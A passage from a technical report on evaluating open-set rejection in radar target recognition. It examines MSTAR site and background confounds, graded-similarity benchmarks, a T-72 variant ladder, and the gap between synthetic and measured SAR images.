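Openness is 0 when every test class is also a training class, and it rises towards 1 as unknown classes outnumber known ones. With ten types, it is about 0.03 when testers withhold one and 0.42 when they withhold eight. Some papers use a shorter version of the formula, 1 − √(training classes / test classes), which gives 0.16 for the seven-and-three split, so two papers can report different openness for identical tests.

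The formula counts classes but ignores how similar they are. Withholding the D7 bulldozer, the ZIL-131 truck and the ZSU-23/4 anti-aircraft gun gives 0.09, and so does withholding the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72, although the second choice leaves the related BTR-60 and T-62 in the library. When Xiao and colleagues plotted the features of a network without their rejection method, those of the withheld vehicles overlapped with those of two library types, the 2S1 howitzer and the BTR-60. In the image-generator test, the hardest generators to reject were also modified versions of ones that remained in the library, and Midjourney 6 was mostly not rejected when Midjourney 7 was known.

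Openness describes the proportions of training and withheld classes in a test, but it does not measure how similar the withheld classes are to the training classes. Readers also need the names of the withheld classes, and preferably a detection rate for each.

### Two collection sites in one data set

A recognizer can also reject a withheld vehicle for reasons unrelated to the vehicle. MSTAR combines data collected at Huntsville in 1995 and at Eglin in 1996. If the withheld types come mostly from one site and the library types from the other, a novelty score can separate them by differences in the ground at the two sites.

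The per-vehicle counts from Wise and colleagues suggest that the common split comes close to this. Only the Eglin collection supplied target images at 30 and 45 degrees. The vehicles with such images, including the 2S1 and the ZSU-23/4, have about 274 chips at 15 degrees and 299 at 17. Several other vehicles have the same counts, so their images probably come from Eglin too. A second group has noticeably fewer chips.

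| Vehicles | Chips of each at 15° | Chips of each at 17° | Probable site |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMP-2 (all three), BTR-70, T-72 numbers 132, 812 and S7 | 191–196 | 228–233 | Huntsville |
| BTR-60 | 195 | 256 | Uncertain |
| 2S1, BRDM-2, D7, T-62, ZIL-131, ZSU-23/4, the other eight T-72s | 271–274 | 296–299 | Eglin |

Xiao and colleagues used T-72 number 132, so all three of their withheld types probably come from Huntsville. At least six of their seven library types probably come from Eglin. The seventh, the BTR-60, has a count that matches the Huntsville vehicles at 15 degrees but neither group at 17, so its origin is unclear. The split therefore probably separates the two collections, with the BTR-60 as the only possible exception.

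A hypothetical detector that ignores the vehicles and rejects every chip from Huntsville shows how much this could matter. On the 15-degree test images, it would reject all 587 unknowns. If the BTR-60 chips came from Eglin, it would also accept all 1,838 known images, for a perfect score. If they came from Huntsville, it would wrongly reject all 195 of them but accept the other 1,643 known images (89%), for an AUROC of 0.95.

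A network can behave a little like this even without information about the sites. Its features describe everything in the chip, including the brightness and texture of the ground. If every training chip shows Eglin ground, the features that respond to ground vary little across the training set. The Mahalanobis distance magnifies differences in features that vary little, so a chip with Huntsville ground can get a high novelty score whatever vehicle it shows.

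The cue can also cause recognition errors. If the BTR-60 is the only library type from Huntsville, a network may learn to associate Huntsville ground with the BTR-60 and then label the withheld vehicles as BTR-60s. This could explain the overlap with the BTR-60 that Xiao and colleagues observed, but so could the resemblance between a BTR-60 and a BTR-70. Their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

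AdaptSAPS has a related weakness, because all its clutter comes from the Huntsville collection, while its confusers and most of its T-72s appear to come from Eglin. In several missions, a recognizer could reject clutter by learning the difference between the sites, helped by the feedback after each chip. Wise and colleagues forbade recognizers to use the site, time or location recorded in the image files, but this does not stop a recognizer from using the ground shown in the image. They also assumed that the collection was not a significant condition and did not divide the data by it.

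### How far networks rely on the background

Shaya's test with the vehicles blanked out is one of several signs that MSTAR's background helps networks identify vehicles. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) notes that the images of an entire class often share one background, and cites a network that learned from clutter alone and identified more than 40% of test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten types. *SAR Image Dataset of Military Ground Targets with Multiple Poses for ATR* also suggests MSTAR may be biased, because some methods classified its images well even with the targets hidden.

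An ordinary network might still ignore the background when it can see the vehicle. Researchers can test this by training on complete chips and then removing part of each test chip. Shaya describes an earlier experiment of this kind, in which accuracy fell from 98% to 33% without the background and to 27% without the vehicle. The network seems to have depended on the background nearly as much as on the vehicle, though some of the drop may have occurred because a vehicle cut out and placed on a blank field looks unlike anything in training.

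*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) used Shapley values to measure how much each part of an image contributed to a network's output. This method averages what a part adds in different combinations with the other parts, rather than relying on a single removal. The paper traced part of the clutter's contribution to the ratio of target brightness to background brightness, which follows a similar pattern in the training and test images of a class. Randomly changing that ratio reduced the contribution, but networks with many parameters still overfitted the clutter.

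All of this evidence concerns how recognizers name vehicles, not how they reject unknown ones. Rejection tests probably contain a background cue too, but the evidence doesn't show how large it is. Measuring it requires a test that varies site and vehicle type separately.

### Controls for false cues

MSTAR allows such a test because the T-72 appears in both groups of vehicles. A tester can train the recognizer on the 2S1, BRDM-2, D7, T-62, ZIL-131 and ZSU-23/4, all probably from Eglin, and withhold every T-72. The recognizer has to reject T-72s from both sites. If it rejects the Huntsville T-72s much more often than the Eglin ones, the site is probably inflating the score. The comparison is imperfect because the Eglin T-72s are also different versions, and some carry fuel barrels or reactive armour.

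For the main score, the simplest remedy is to take known and unknown vehicles from the same site. The Eglin group has seven types, including the T-72, so there are 35 ways to withhold three of them. Using only this group excludes the BMP-2 and BTR-70, two of the more interesting military types.

Known and unknown test images should also match in depression angle and in their spread of aspect angles. The usual test matches depression angles by taking both sets at 15 degrees. At 30 degrees, MSTAR has only the 2S1, the BRDM-2, the ZSU-23/4, one T-72 and the SLICY test object, so a tester who gathered every available image of the withheld types could end up with steep views of the unknowns and only shallow views of the knowns.

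Sensor settings matter most when testers combine data sets. If the known ships came from OpenSARShip and the unknown ones from FUSARShip, a detector could separate them by resolution alone, since one set has 20-metre resolution and the other 1.5-metre. MSTAR avoids the crudest form of this problem because it used the same radar at both sites.

Processing can still reintroduce a difference between chips. MSTAR's target chips range from 54 by 54 to 192 by 193 pixels, and its clutter chips are all 128 by 128. Rescaling every chip to one size changes the apparent scale of the vehicle and the grain of the speckle by an amount that depends on the chip's original size. Cropping every chip to the same number of pixels around its centre keeps the scale constant. If a chip is too small to crop, the padding around it needs checking, since a network can easily recognize a border of zeros.

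Matching covers only the differences that testers have thought of. To look for others, testers can also blank out the vehicle and its shadow in every test chip and recompute the novelty scores. Shaya describes background controls like this as a standard way to detect shortcuts. With the vehicles gone, known and unknown chips should be indistinguishable, and the AUROC should fall to about 0.5. If it stays at 0.8, something other than the vehicle separates the groups. A result of 0.5 is less conclusive, because blanking may disturb the features enough to hide a cue.

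### Larger sets

Withholding three of ten vehicle types gives only a small sample of the unknown vehicles a recognizer might meet, so the statistical uncertainty is large. *NUDT4MSTAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset, also known as ATRNet-STAR, with 194,324 images of 40 vehicle types. A tester could withhold 12 types and still train on 28. The openness would be 0.09, the same as for three of ten, but the detection rate would be measured on four times as many unknown types. There are about 5.6 billion ways to choose the 12, so random draws are the only practical way to cover the possibilities.

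The set also sorts its 40 types into 21 classes and four broader categories. Testers can withhold one type while keeping others in its class, then withhold the entire class, and compare the two detection rates. MSTAR allows this comparison only for its few pairs of related types.

Its makers moved the vehicles around while collecting the city and factory scenes so that a type would not always appear against the same surroundings. The radar images also come with detailed records of the target and the imaging conditions, which makes matching easier. However, only 11 of the 40 types appear in woodland and on bare soil, while all 40 appear in the city, factory and sandstone scenes. If a tester withholds types from the other 29 and uses all five scenes, the woodland images will contain only known vehicles, and the detector can treat trees as a sign of a familiar target. Using only the three scenes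 that contain all 40 types avoids this.

All 40 types are civilian, so the set is better suited to studying rejection methods than to estimating how a military recognizer will perform. Liu and colleagues also describe NUAAminiSAR, a set of radar images of eight military vehicles and an aeroplane, taken from several depression angles in a national defence park. It would partly solve the problems of site and angle, but they do not list it as open access.

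Even with more vehicle types, a test set built by withholding classes can only include vehicles that somebody has already obtained, placed in front of a sensor and labelled. The withheld vehicles were usually imaged on the same ground and in the same weeks as those in the library. Old and widely exported equipment is easier to obtain than a new design, so the withheld classes lean towards vehicles that analysts know well. To represent a vehicle that nobody has imaged, testers have to modify a vehicle they possess or compute synthetic images.

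## Near variants of known vehicles

A near variant is a vehicle that differs from a library type only in version, equipment or configuration, such as a T-72 with fuel drums or armour blocks bolted on. Testers can therefore create an unknown target by modifying a known vehicle. Near variants are difficult test objects because the novelty score depends mostly on how closely an object resembles the library.

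A network trained to separate a few vehicle types learns features such as hulls, turrets and gun barrels. Many vehicles outside the library also have these features, so the network can confuse them with known types. *SpHOR* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2025) calls this confusion the "familiarity trap".

The similarity of unknown classes to the known ones can matter much more than their number, which openness measures. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, tested classifiers trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes against two sets of 1,000 other classes, one close to the training classes in ImageNet's category tree and one distant. AUROC was five to six points lower on the close set. Raising the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points.

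A test should therefore include unknowns at several levels of similarity to the known vehicles. Testers need to assign these levels, and choose the withheld classes, before they see any scores.

### Three ways to grade likeness

The easiest way to judge how close a vehicle is to a known one is by its engineering lineage, meaning its manufacturer, family and variant, which can be looked up in a reference book. But lineage includes some differences that a sensor can't detect and leaves out others that it can. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the T-72's engine vibrates less than the T-62's, which would make no difference to a radar image. FAS also notes that a T-72 can carry two 200-litre fuel drums on the rear of its hull, which add two large metal cylinders to the image without changing the tank's lineage.

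Even the same tank can look quite different in radar images when its turret is turned. In *Recognizing articulated objects in SAR images*, Jones and Bhanu (2001) compared MSTAR images of one T-72 with its turret facing forward and with it turned 45 degrees. Of the 40 strongest radar reflections, only 17% stayed in the same pixel, and 58% stayed within one pixel.

The next yardstick is a list of physical attributes. Vaze and colleagues used one for a set of bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. For each species they computed how often each attribute appears, which gives a list of 312 numbers, and scaled the list to length 1. The similarity of two species is then the dot product of their lists,

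s(i, j) = m_i · m_j

which is 1 for identical proportions and 0 for no attributes in common. The grade of an unknown species depends on its similarity to the most similar known species.

For vehicles, the result depends heavily on which attributes are on the list. A crude checklist might have six: tracks, turret, long gun, side skirts, fuel drums and armour blocks. A plain T-72 has the first four, a modified T-72 has all six, and a T-62 without skirts or drums has the first three. The similarity to the plain T-72 is 0.82 for the modified T-72 and 0.87 for the T-62, so this checklist ranks the T-62 as closer to the library than a T-72 with extra equipment. Weighting the attributes by how much they change the image would help, but someone has to choose the weights.

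Testers can also measure the distance between vehicles in the feature space of a model that isn't part of the recognizer. This method uses the images and needs no attribute list, but the distances reflect whatever the model responds to. General photo models are a doubtful choice for radar. In early tests, Shaya found that features from CLIP, a model trained on captioned photographs, and from a radar version of it were much worse at identifying MSTAR vehicles than networks trained for the task. A model trained on radar images may respond strongly to the ground. The radar model SARATR-X still classified 79.2% of MSTAR chips correctly with the vehicles blanked out, compared with 73.3% for a network pretrained on photographs. Two vehicles could therefore be close in its feature space because they stood in the same field.

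Testers should not use the recognizer under test to grade the difficulty of unknowns. If they sort the unknowns by its novelty scores and call the lowest third "hard", the recognizer is bound to do badly on that group, whatever the objects look like. A rival with different weaknesses would look better merely because testers did not choose the group from the rival's failures. Grading with a separate model only partly removes this circularity if that model and the recognizer were built on the same pretrained network.

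No single measure is sufficient, though testers can be more confident in a ranking if two measures produce it. Where the measures give different rankings, as with the modified T-72 and the T-62, the test should include both vehicles.

### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

The best-known graded test is the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which Vaze and colleagues built from existing photo collections. In its aircraft section, the closest to a military problem, a classifier is trained on 50 aircraft variants and tested with 50 others as unknowns, graded by how closely their designs are related to those of the training variants.

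| Grade | Relation to the known aircraft | Variants | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | New maker | 20 | 667 |
| Medium | Known maker, new family | 17 | 565 |
| Hard | Known family, new variant | 13 | 433 |

If the only known Airbus is the A330-200, the A330-300 is a hard unknown and any A320 is a medium one. The benchmark's classifier labels aircraft by variant rather than type, so it should reject the A330-300 as unknown.

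Descent works fairly well for aircraft because, according to Vaze and colleagues, the hierarchy matches visual similarity. It works less well for the benchmark's cars, where they graded unknowns by make, model, body type and year. They said these grades were the most difficult to define, since cars with similar names may not look alike, and they merged the medium and hard grades because the two were about equally close to the known cars.

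They also merged the medium and hard aircraft for scoring. The hard aircraft are new variants of a known family, so they are the grade most like a near variant of a tank. Medium images make up 57% of the merged group, so its score does not show how well a classifier rejects the hard ones.

The table below gives AUROC for the aircraft in the original paper and two later ones. All four rows use the same novelty score, based on the largest raw output before softmax. This score would have flagged the farm shed in the earlier example as unknown, because its raw outputs were all very low.

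| Source | Pretraining | Easy | Medium and hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaze and colleagues, 2021 | Scenes, without labels | 0.907 | 0.823 |
| *SpHOR*, 2025 | ImageNet | 0.915 | 0.811 |
| *SpHOR*, 2025 | None | 0.897 | 0.815 |
| *SmoothOperator*, 2026 | Scenes, with labels | 0.861 | 0.771 |

The last row comes from *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which added a training refinement to the 2025 method. The highest result in the 2025 paper, with ImageNet pretraining and a different novelty score, was 0.931 on easy aircraft and 0.831 on the others.

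The papers trained their networks differently, so the rows are not a clean record of progress or decline. Vaze and colleagues avoided pretraining on ImageNet because some of its classes overlap with the test. The 2025 paper did pretrain on ImageNet, partly because the original pretrained network was no longer available. Its rerun of the 2021 method from ImageNet weights scored only 0.852 and 0.737, so training details can shift the score by more than most new methods do. The gap between the grades is steadier, at 0.08 to 0.11 in every row, so five years of research did not make similar aircraft much easier to reject relative to dissimilar ones.

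However, the grades do not predict difficulty for every method. In the 2025 paper, one combination of training and novelty score had an AUROC of 0.46 on the easy aircraft and 0.67 on the others. A tester who tested only the hard group, assuming the method would do better on easier aircraft, would have missed this failure.

### Near, far and farther objects

Similarity has a different effect when software must also find the objects. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) tested object detectors, which search a scene and draw a box around each object they name. The detectors had learned 20 everyday categories, including dogs, cats, horses and couches. The researchers hand-picked near unknowns, such as foxes, leopards, zebras and beds, and put less similar objects in a far group. They checked the grouping using distances between CLIP features.

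A third group, "farther", came from detectors trained on a driving data set, whose images were less like the test images. This label is less independent of the results than the others, because the researchers chose it after considering the results as well as the CLIP distances. The comparison between near and far is also cleaner because the "farther" group involves different training data.

The detectors and their novelty scores correctly flagged about 14% of near unknowns. In the farther group, scores based on the classifier's outputs flagged about 3%, and scores based on its features flagged about 9%. Near unknowns were also mistaken for a known category most often, while the detectors failed to detect most of the dissimilar objects at all.

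AUROC showed no clear trend across the three groups, because it counts only objects that the detector boxed. In an older version of the test, one detector drew no boxes in 59% of the images in one group, so those images did not affect its AUROC.

A military recognizer with a pre-screener can fail in the same way. An unfamiliar launcher may not stand out enough for the pre-screener to cut out a chip, so the classifier has nothing to reject. Tests on ready-made MSTAR chips skip this stage, so they can make very unusual objects look easier to handle than they are. A test on full scenes should separately count the unknowns that the system rejects, assigns to a library class, or never detects.

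### A ladder for the T-72

Testers can build a similar scale for a recognizer whose library contains one plain T-72 and none of the other vehicles below. Each step on the scale differs more from that tank. The correct answers follow the usual rule, set before the test, that library entries stand for vehicle types, not versions.

| Rung | Example in MSTAR | Probable site | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
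| Another serial number | T-72 number 812 or S7 | Huntsville | Accept |
| Added fuel drums | A T-72 with fuel barrels | Eglin | Accept |
| Reactive armour | T-72 number A32 | Eglin | Accept |
| Another tank | T-62 | Eglin | Reject |
| Another tracked fighting vehicle | BMP-2 | Huntsville | Reject |
| Truck | ZIL-131 | Eglin | Reject |
| Geometric test object | SLICY | Eglin | Reject |

The T-72 with reactive armour and the T-62 fall on opposite sides of the boundary between known and unknown targets. The boundary is awkward here because both are tanks with a turret and a long gun, and the attribute checklist put them in the opposite order.

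Swapping one of MSTAR's three commonly used T-72s for another changes more than the serial number. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) notes that the three differ slightly in equipment, such as side skirts. Testers should also check whether T-72 number A32 carries fuel barrels as well as reactive armour, because a test on it would then combine two changes.

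The collection sites cause a larger problem. If the training tank is number 132, which probably comes from Huntsville, the ground matches the training images on the top rung, differs on the next three, matches again for the BMP-2 and then differs again. A recognizer that responds to the ground would reject too many T-72s with fuel drums and too few BMP-2s. Testers can avoid most of this problem by training on a plain T-72 from Eglin and replacing the BMP-2 with the 2S1 howitzer, which is also tracked and probably also comes from Eglin. They can then use the Huntsville T-72s to check separately how much the ground matters.

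### One threshold for two kinds of error

On this ladder, moving the threshold so that the recognizer wrongly accepts fewer T-62s makes it wrongly reject more T-72s. The invented results below show the share of images a recognizer rejects at two thresholds on its novelty score.

| Object | Correct answer | Rejected above 60 | Rejected above 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training T-72, new images | Accept | 5% | 15% |
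| Another serial number | Accept | 8% | 22% |
| Added fuel drums | Accept | 15% | 38% |
| Reactive armour | Accept | 30% | 60% |
| T-62 | Reject | 35% | 65% |
| BMP-2 | Reject | 70% | 90% |
| ZIL-131 | Reject | 90% | 98% |
| SLICY | Reject | 99% | 100% |

At a threshold of 60, the recognizer accepts 95% of new images of its training tank and rejects an average of about 74% of the unknowns, but it accepts nearly two thirds of the T-62s. At a threshold of 40, it rejects an average of 88% of the unknowns and 65% of the T-62s, but it also rejects 60% of the T-72s with reactive armour. A report that gave only the result for the training tank and the average for the unknowns would omit this loss.

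No threshold can reliably separate the T-62 from the T-72 with reactive armour for this recognizer, because their novelty scores overlap almost completely. Developers would need a score that responds less to added equipment and more to the shape of the hull and turret. In *Recognizing MSTAR target variants and articulations*, Bhanu and Jones (1999) offer some evidence that this is possible. They found that many radar reflections from modified vehicles stayed within one pixel of their usual place and within about ten percent of their usual strength, and they used these stable reflections to recognize modified vehicles from models of unmodified ones. But a T-62 may share some of the same reflections, so a recognizer that accepts modified T-72s this way might still fail to reject T-62s.

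### Tests with modified vehicles

The MSTAR program planned for such changes from the start. Keydel and colleagues list its extended operating conditions, which include turned turrets and other moving parts, different equipment, partial concealment, variation between vehicles of the same type, and changes in the radar's viewing angle. Later researchers chose their own sets of conditions, which makes results hard to compare. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, counted more than 33 different extended-condition set-ups on MSTAR.

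In the most common test of vehicle versions, the training set contains BMP-2 number 9563, T-72 number 132, a BTR-60 and a T-62. The test set adds 778 images of two other BMP-2s and two other T-72s, taken at a depression angle of 15 degrees. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) still used BMP-2 and T-72 versions as an extended condition.

This test does not measure wrongful rejection. Every test vehicle belongs to a library type, and the recognizer normally has to name it, so software that never rejects anything can get a perfect score, and many methods get nearly perfect ones. *ATRNet-STAR* reports that algorithms have reached peak performance on MSTAR's version tests, but warns that results from such ideal collection conditions cannot show that the recognition problem is solved. A recognizer could correctly name 99% of modified T-72s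 when it has to pick a library type, yet reject many of them once a rejection threshold is added.

Some tests do measure both errors. In *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) trained a network on six MSTAR types and treated the other four as unknown. The table gives their results with the largest training sets, 100 images per type.

| Test condition | Known images accepted | Unknown images accepted |
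|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.9% | 0.4% |
| Other versions of known types | 94.6% | 0.9% |
| Different depression angle | 97.0% | 8.0% |

With other versions, the share of known images that the network failed to accept rose from 2.1% to 5.4%. The ladder is meant to expose this loss, though it is much smaller here than in the invented example. The loss was also inconsistent, since with only 20 training images per type the network accepted about 90% of known images in both conditions. Changing the depression angle mainly increased false acceptances, to about one unknown image in twelve. All these rates pool several vehicle types, so they do not show whether T-62s or trucks caused the false acceptances.

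Another of their experiments suggests that the conflict hardly exists. With the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72 as known types and the other seven as unknown, the network accepted 99.7% of known images and only 0.4% of unknown ones. If the test used the usual 1,838 images of the seven unknown types at 15 degrees, 0.4% is about seven images. Even if all seven were of T-62s, the network would have rejected 97% of the T-62 images while accepting almost every T-72 image.

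However, this is the split that Xiao and colleagues used, with the known and unknown types swapped, so the network may have relied partly on differences in the ground between the two sites. A fairer test would use T-72s and T-62s from Eglin alone and include the T-72s with fuel barrels and reactive armour among the vehicles the network should accept.

Matching the viewing angle matters here too. In Shaya's experiments with civilian vehicles, networks trained at a single depression angle correctly named 83 to 89% of images at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, to 39% at 30 degrees and to 26% at 45. These figures measure naming rather than novelty detection, but a known vehicle at an unfamiliar angle could easily get a higher novelty score than an unknown one at a familiar angle, so testers should run the full series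 of tests at the library's angle first, then repeat it at others.

The results should have a separate line for each rung, with acceptance rates for the modified T-72s and rejection rates for the other objects, all at the same threshold. Each line should also give the number of images and the number of different vehicles it covers. MSTAR has only one T-72 with reactive armour, so even a few hundred images of it show the same tank. For the invented recognizer, the most useful lines would show that, at a threshold of 60, it accepts 70% of images of T-72s with reactive armour and rejects 35% of images of T-62s. A user could then decide which error is worse on a given mission, and whether any threshold makes the recognizer good enough to use.

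## Simulated and rendered objects

Testers can rarely change one thing at a time on real tanks, such as MSTAR's T-72 with reactive armour. In a computer model, they can add only the armour and compute a new radar image of the same tank on the same ground.

Simulation can also supply vehicles that testers cannot obtain, such as an opponent's newest launcher or vehicles that a recognizer will encounter in ten years but that do not exist yet. Gray (2023), in *Autonomous Target Acquisition (ATA) Tech Showcase*, a briefing from the US Air Force laboratory for air-launched weapons, lists "denied" targets among the difficulties of synthetic data, along with the accuracy of the computer models and the validation of the resulting images. These difficulties compound one another, because when nobody has had access to a vehicle, the tester has to guess parts of its shape and has no real image to check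 the result against.

### From a computer model to a radar chip

A simulation starts with a three-dimensional model, a mesh of small flat facets. SAMPLE pairs measured and synthetic radar images of the same vehicles, and its developers began with models built by the MSTAR program. According to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, they corrected errors and rejected several models that lacked detail or major parts. They then moved doors, hatches and equipment to match photographs and written records of one particular vehicle of each type. The radar's wavelength is about 3 centimetres, so they had to check parts that small.

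*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* describes a quicker method that uses one ready-made model from the internet for each vehicle type, without trying to match it to the vehicles in the measured images. This is closer to what a tester could do for a vehicle known only from a few pictures.

The tester next assigns each facet a material, which determines how strongly the facet reflects radar waves. The simulator, in this case a French program called Salsa, then sends rays towards the model and traces them as they bounce between hull, turret and ground. It treats each ray as a straight line between bounces and computes the returning wave only at the last facet the ray hits. This is an approximation, but solving the full equations for the electromagnetic field would take far too long for thousands of images.

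The rays have to be dense enough to capture the vehicle's shape. Recognizers trained only on the synthetic images correctly classified 85% of measured MSTAR images when the simulation used one ray per square centimetre, but only 42% when it used one ray per 1,000 square centimetres.

Salsa's fast mode traces the rays once, from the middle of the radar's path, instead of simulating the hundreds or thousands of pulses that a real SAR combines. It places the returns on a grid to form a perfectly sharp image without noise, then adds the blur and thermal noise of the chosen radar. On one graphics card, Salsa produced 21,600 images of ten vehicles in about seven minutes, covering three depression angles and every half degree of rotation. The shortcut leaves out effects that build up along the radar's path, such as gradual changes in shadow.

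The last step is to add the background, which also affects the image of the vehicle because many rays bounce off both the vehicle and the ground. Without these shared bounces, recognizers trained on Salsa images scored 77.9% on MSTAR. Flat ground raised this to 79.4%, and nine rough surfaces gave scores between 82.3% and 86.4%. Soil moisture made little difference.

The tester can simulate the clutter around the vehicle or insert the vehicle into a measured scene. In *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection*, Camus, Louvigné and colleagues (2024) inserted simulated vehicles into MSTAR's background scenes. Their software cut the area of the vehicle's shadow out of the scene, filled it with radar noise, blurred it as the sensor would, and added the vehicle.

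### Camera images and scale models

Ordinary computer graphics can produce visible-light images from a model, a light source, a camera and a background. Infrared images also need a temperature for every surface, which depends on the engine, the sun and the weather. Gray notes that simulation benefits from the games and video industries, but mostly not in the bands weapon designers want.

In *Open Set Recognition of Aircraft in Aerial Imagery using Synthetic Template Models*, Bapst, Tran and colleagues (2017) at Sandia National Laboratories rendered the known targets instead of the unknown ones. They rendered a C-130 transport aircraft from directly above, against a black background and without shadows, and made 2,000 training chips by shifting, rotating, scaling and blurring the image. They did the same for the P-3 patrol aircraft, then tested the recognizers on chips from Google Earth.

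Real C-130s still scored differently from most other aircraft, but their scores also differed from those of the rendered C-130s. A threshold set on the renderings alone would have rejected many real C-130s, so the researchers needed real images of the target to set it. They also acknowledged a bias from cutting every chip to fit a C-130, since smaller aircraft left wide margins and larger ones were cut off at the edges.

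A physical scale model avoids the approximations of ray tracing because real waves bounce off a real object. *SAR Image Dataset of Military Ground Targets with Multiple Poses for ATR* describes 1,480 images of 1.7-metre models of the T-64 and T-72 on a turntable, in four variants and with different gun, turret and depression angles. Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2019), in *Military Ground Targets Database (MGTD) for SAR ATR*, offer the images on request from Cranfield University. The radar's bandwidth was 5 gigahertz, which gives a resolution along the line of sight of

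c / (2 × bandwidth) = (3 × 10⁸) / (2 × 5 × 10⁹) = 0.03 metres

A resolution of three centimetres on a small model is comparable, relative to its size, to what airborne radars achieve on a full-size tank. But the wavelength has to shrink with the model too. If the models are about a quarter of full size, waves of 1.7 to 2.3 centimetres scatter from them roughly as waves of 7 to 9 centimetres would from a real tank, whereas MSTAR's radar used waves of about 3 centimetres. The models also sit on a turntable instead of natural ground. A recognizer trained on MSTAR could reject a T-64 model because of either difference, so the model would be a poor unknown for that recognizer. It would be a much better unknown for a recognizer whose library contains the T-72 model from the same turntable.

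### The gap between SAMPLE's measured and synthetic images

SAMPLE's public part contains 1,345 pairs of images, each with a measured image and a synthetic one that matches its vehicle, pose and viewing angle. The ten vehicle types include the American M1 and M60 tanks and the T-72. The images cover only aspect angles from 10 to 80 degrees, which leaves out vehicles seen exactly from the front, side or rear.

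The vehicles' position and brightness agree well between the measured and simulated images, but the backgrounds visibly differ. The simulated ground is flat and empty, with a statistically rough surface, while the real ground has slopes, rocks, plants and several kinds of soil. The simulated vehicles also lack dents and dirt. When SAMPLE's developers plotted the features of a network trained on measured images, the two versions of each vehicle mostly lay near each other but formed somewhat separate groups.

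These differences can sharply reduce a recognizer's accuracy. SAMPLE's developers got nearly perfect accuracy by training and testing on measured images. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* reports that networks trained on the unaltered synthetic images averaged 11 to 26% accuracy per class on measured ones, where chance is 10%. Adding heavy random noise to the training images raised this to between 73 and 92%.

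Inkawhich and colleagues got close to 95% by combining several training methods, but it probably helped that SAMPLE's pairs match closely. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, say that this result drops to 66% in a slightly less favourable scenario. They argue that vehicles in the field may differ far more from their computer models than SAMPLE's do.

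The gap between synthetic and measured images affects a rejection test even more, because a novelty score is supposed to respond to differences from the training images. If the images of known vehicles are measured and those of unknown vehicles are synthetic, a recognizer can do well on the test by detecting which images are synthetic. In photo classification, *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that all the novelty detectors it examined responded to altered images of known classes.

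Training on synthetic confusers can make the problem worse. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that detectors trained on extra unknowns from another data set tend to overfit the difference between the data sets. A recognizer that learned from simulated bulldozers to reject simulated images would do very well at rejecting a simulated launcher but might do badly at rejecting a real one.

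### Library vehicles flagged as outliers

For the networks trained on noisy synthetic images, the latent-space study also measured how often novelty detection flags known vehicles. To score a new image x, the software scaled the image's features f(x) to length 1 and found the distance to the nearest of 10,000 noisy synthetic reference images:

score(x) = min over i of ‖ f(x)/‖f(x)‖ − f(xᵢ)/‖f(xᵢ)‖ ‖

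The researchers set the threshold so that about 1% of the reference images would count as outliers. They examined four of their 50 networks in detail.

| Test images | Number of images | Flagged as outliers, lowest to highest of four networks |
|---|---|---|
| New synthetic images with the training noise | 10,000 | 130–164 (1.3–1.6%) |
| Measured images of library vehicles | 1,345 | 213–432 (16–32%) |
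| Synthetic images without noise | 1,345 | 650–1,238 (48–92%) |
| Measured images at a depression angle of about 30 degrees | 114 | 93–109 (82–96%) |
| Photographs of small objects | 7,200 | All |
| Random noise | 7,200 | All |

The first four rows contain only library vehicles. One network flagged 92% of the clean synthetic images as unknown but only 30% of the measured ones, although both sets show the same vehicles in the same poses. A tester who had labelled the synthetic images "unknown" could have reported that the network detected 92% of unknowns and accepted 70% of knowns, even though the test contained no unknown vehicles.

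Although the networks had trained on synthetic data, they flagged the clean synthetic images more often than the measured ones. Perhaps speckle made the real radar images look more like the noisy training set. The cue therefore doesn't always help a tester who uses synthetic unknowns. With these networks, testing synthetic knowns against measured unknowns could make the recognizer look worse than it is.

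The four networks correctly named 92 to 98% of the clean synthetic images they flagged, so rejecting those images would mostly have discarded correct answers. The flag was more useful on the measured images, where accuracy was 52 to 78% on flagged images and 76 to 92% on the others.

### Testing known and unknown vehicles in both kinds of image

A tester can separate the effect of the simulator from the effect of the vehicle by testing four groups of images instead of two. Suppose a recognizer accepts 95% of measured images of library vehicles and rejects 90% of synthetic images of unknown ones. To add the other two groups, the tester simulates the library vehicles and finds measured images of some unknown vehicles. Here are invented results for 100 images in each group.

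| | Measured images rejected | Synthetic images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Known vehicles | 5% | 80% |
| Unknown vehicles | 35% | 90% |

The original test compared 5% with 90%, a difference of 85 points. Switching from measured to simulated images of the same known vehicles accounts for 75 of those points. Replacing the known vehicles with unknown ones adds only 10 points, with a standard error of about 5 even if all the images are independent. Little of the score is therefore due to novelty. On measured images, which are what the user cares about, the detection rate is 35%.

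The synthetic column may understate the recognizer's ability, since it already rejects most synthetic images at this threshold, leaving the rate little room to rise. The tester can check this by setting a separate threshold that accepts 95% of the synthetic known vehicles. If the recognizer then rejects about 30% of the synthetic unknowns, the simulated and measured tests give roughly the same result for how well it separates the vehicles. The 30% does not predict the rejection rate in service, however, because the recognizer uses the threshold for measured images there.

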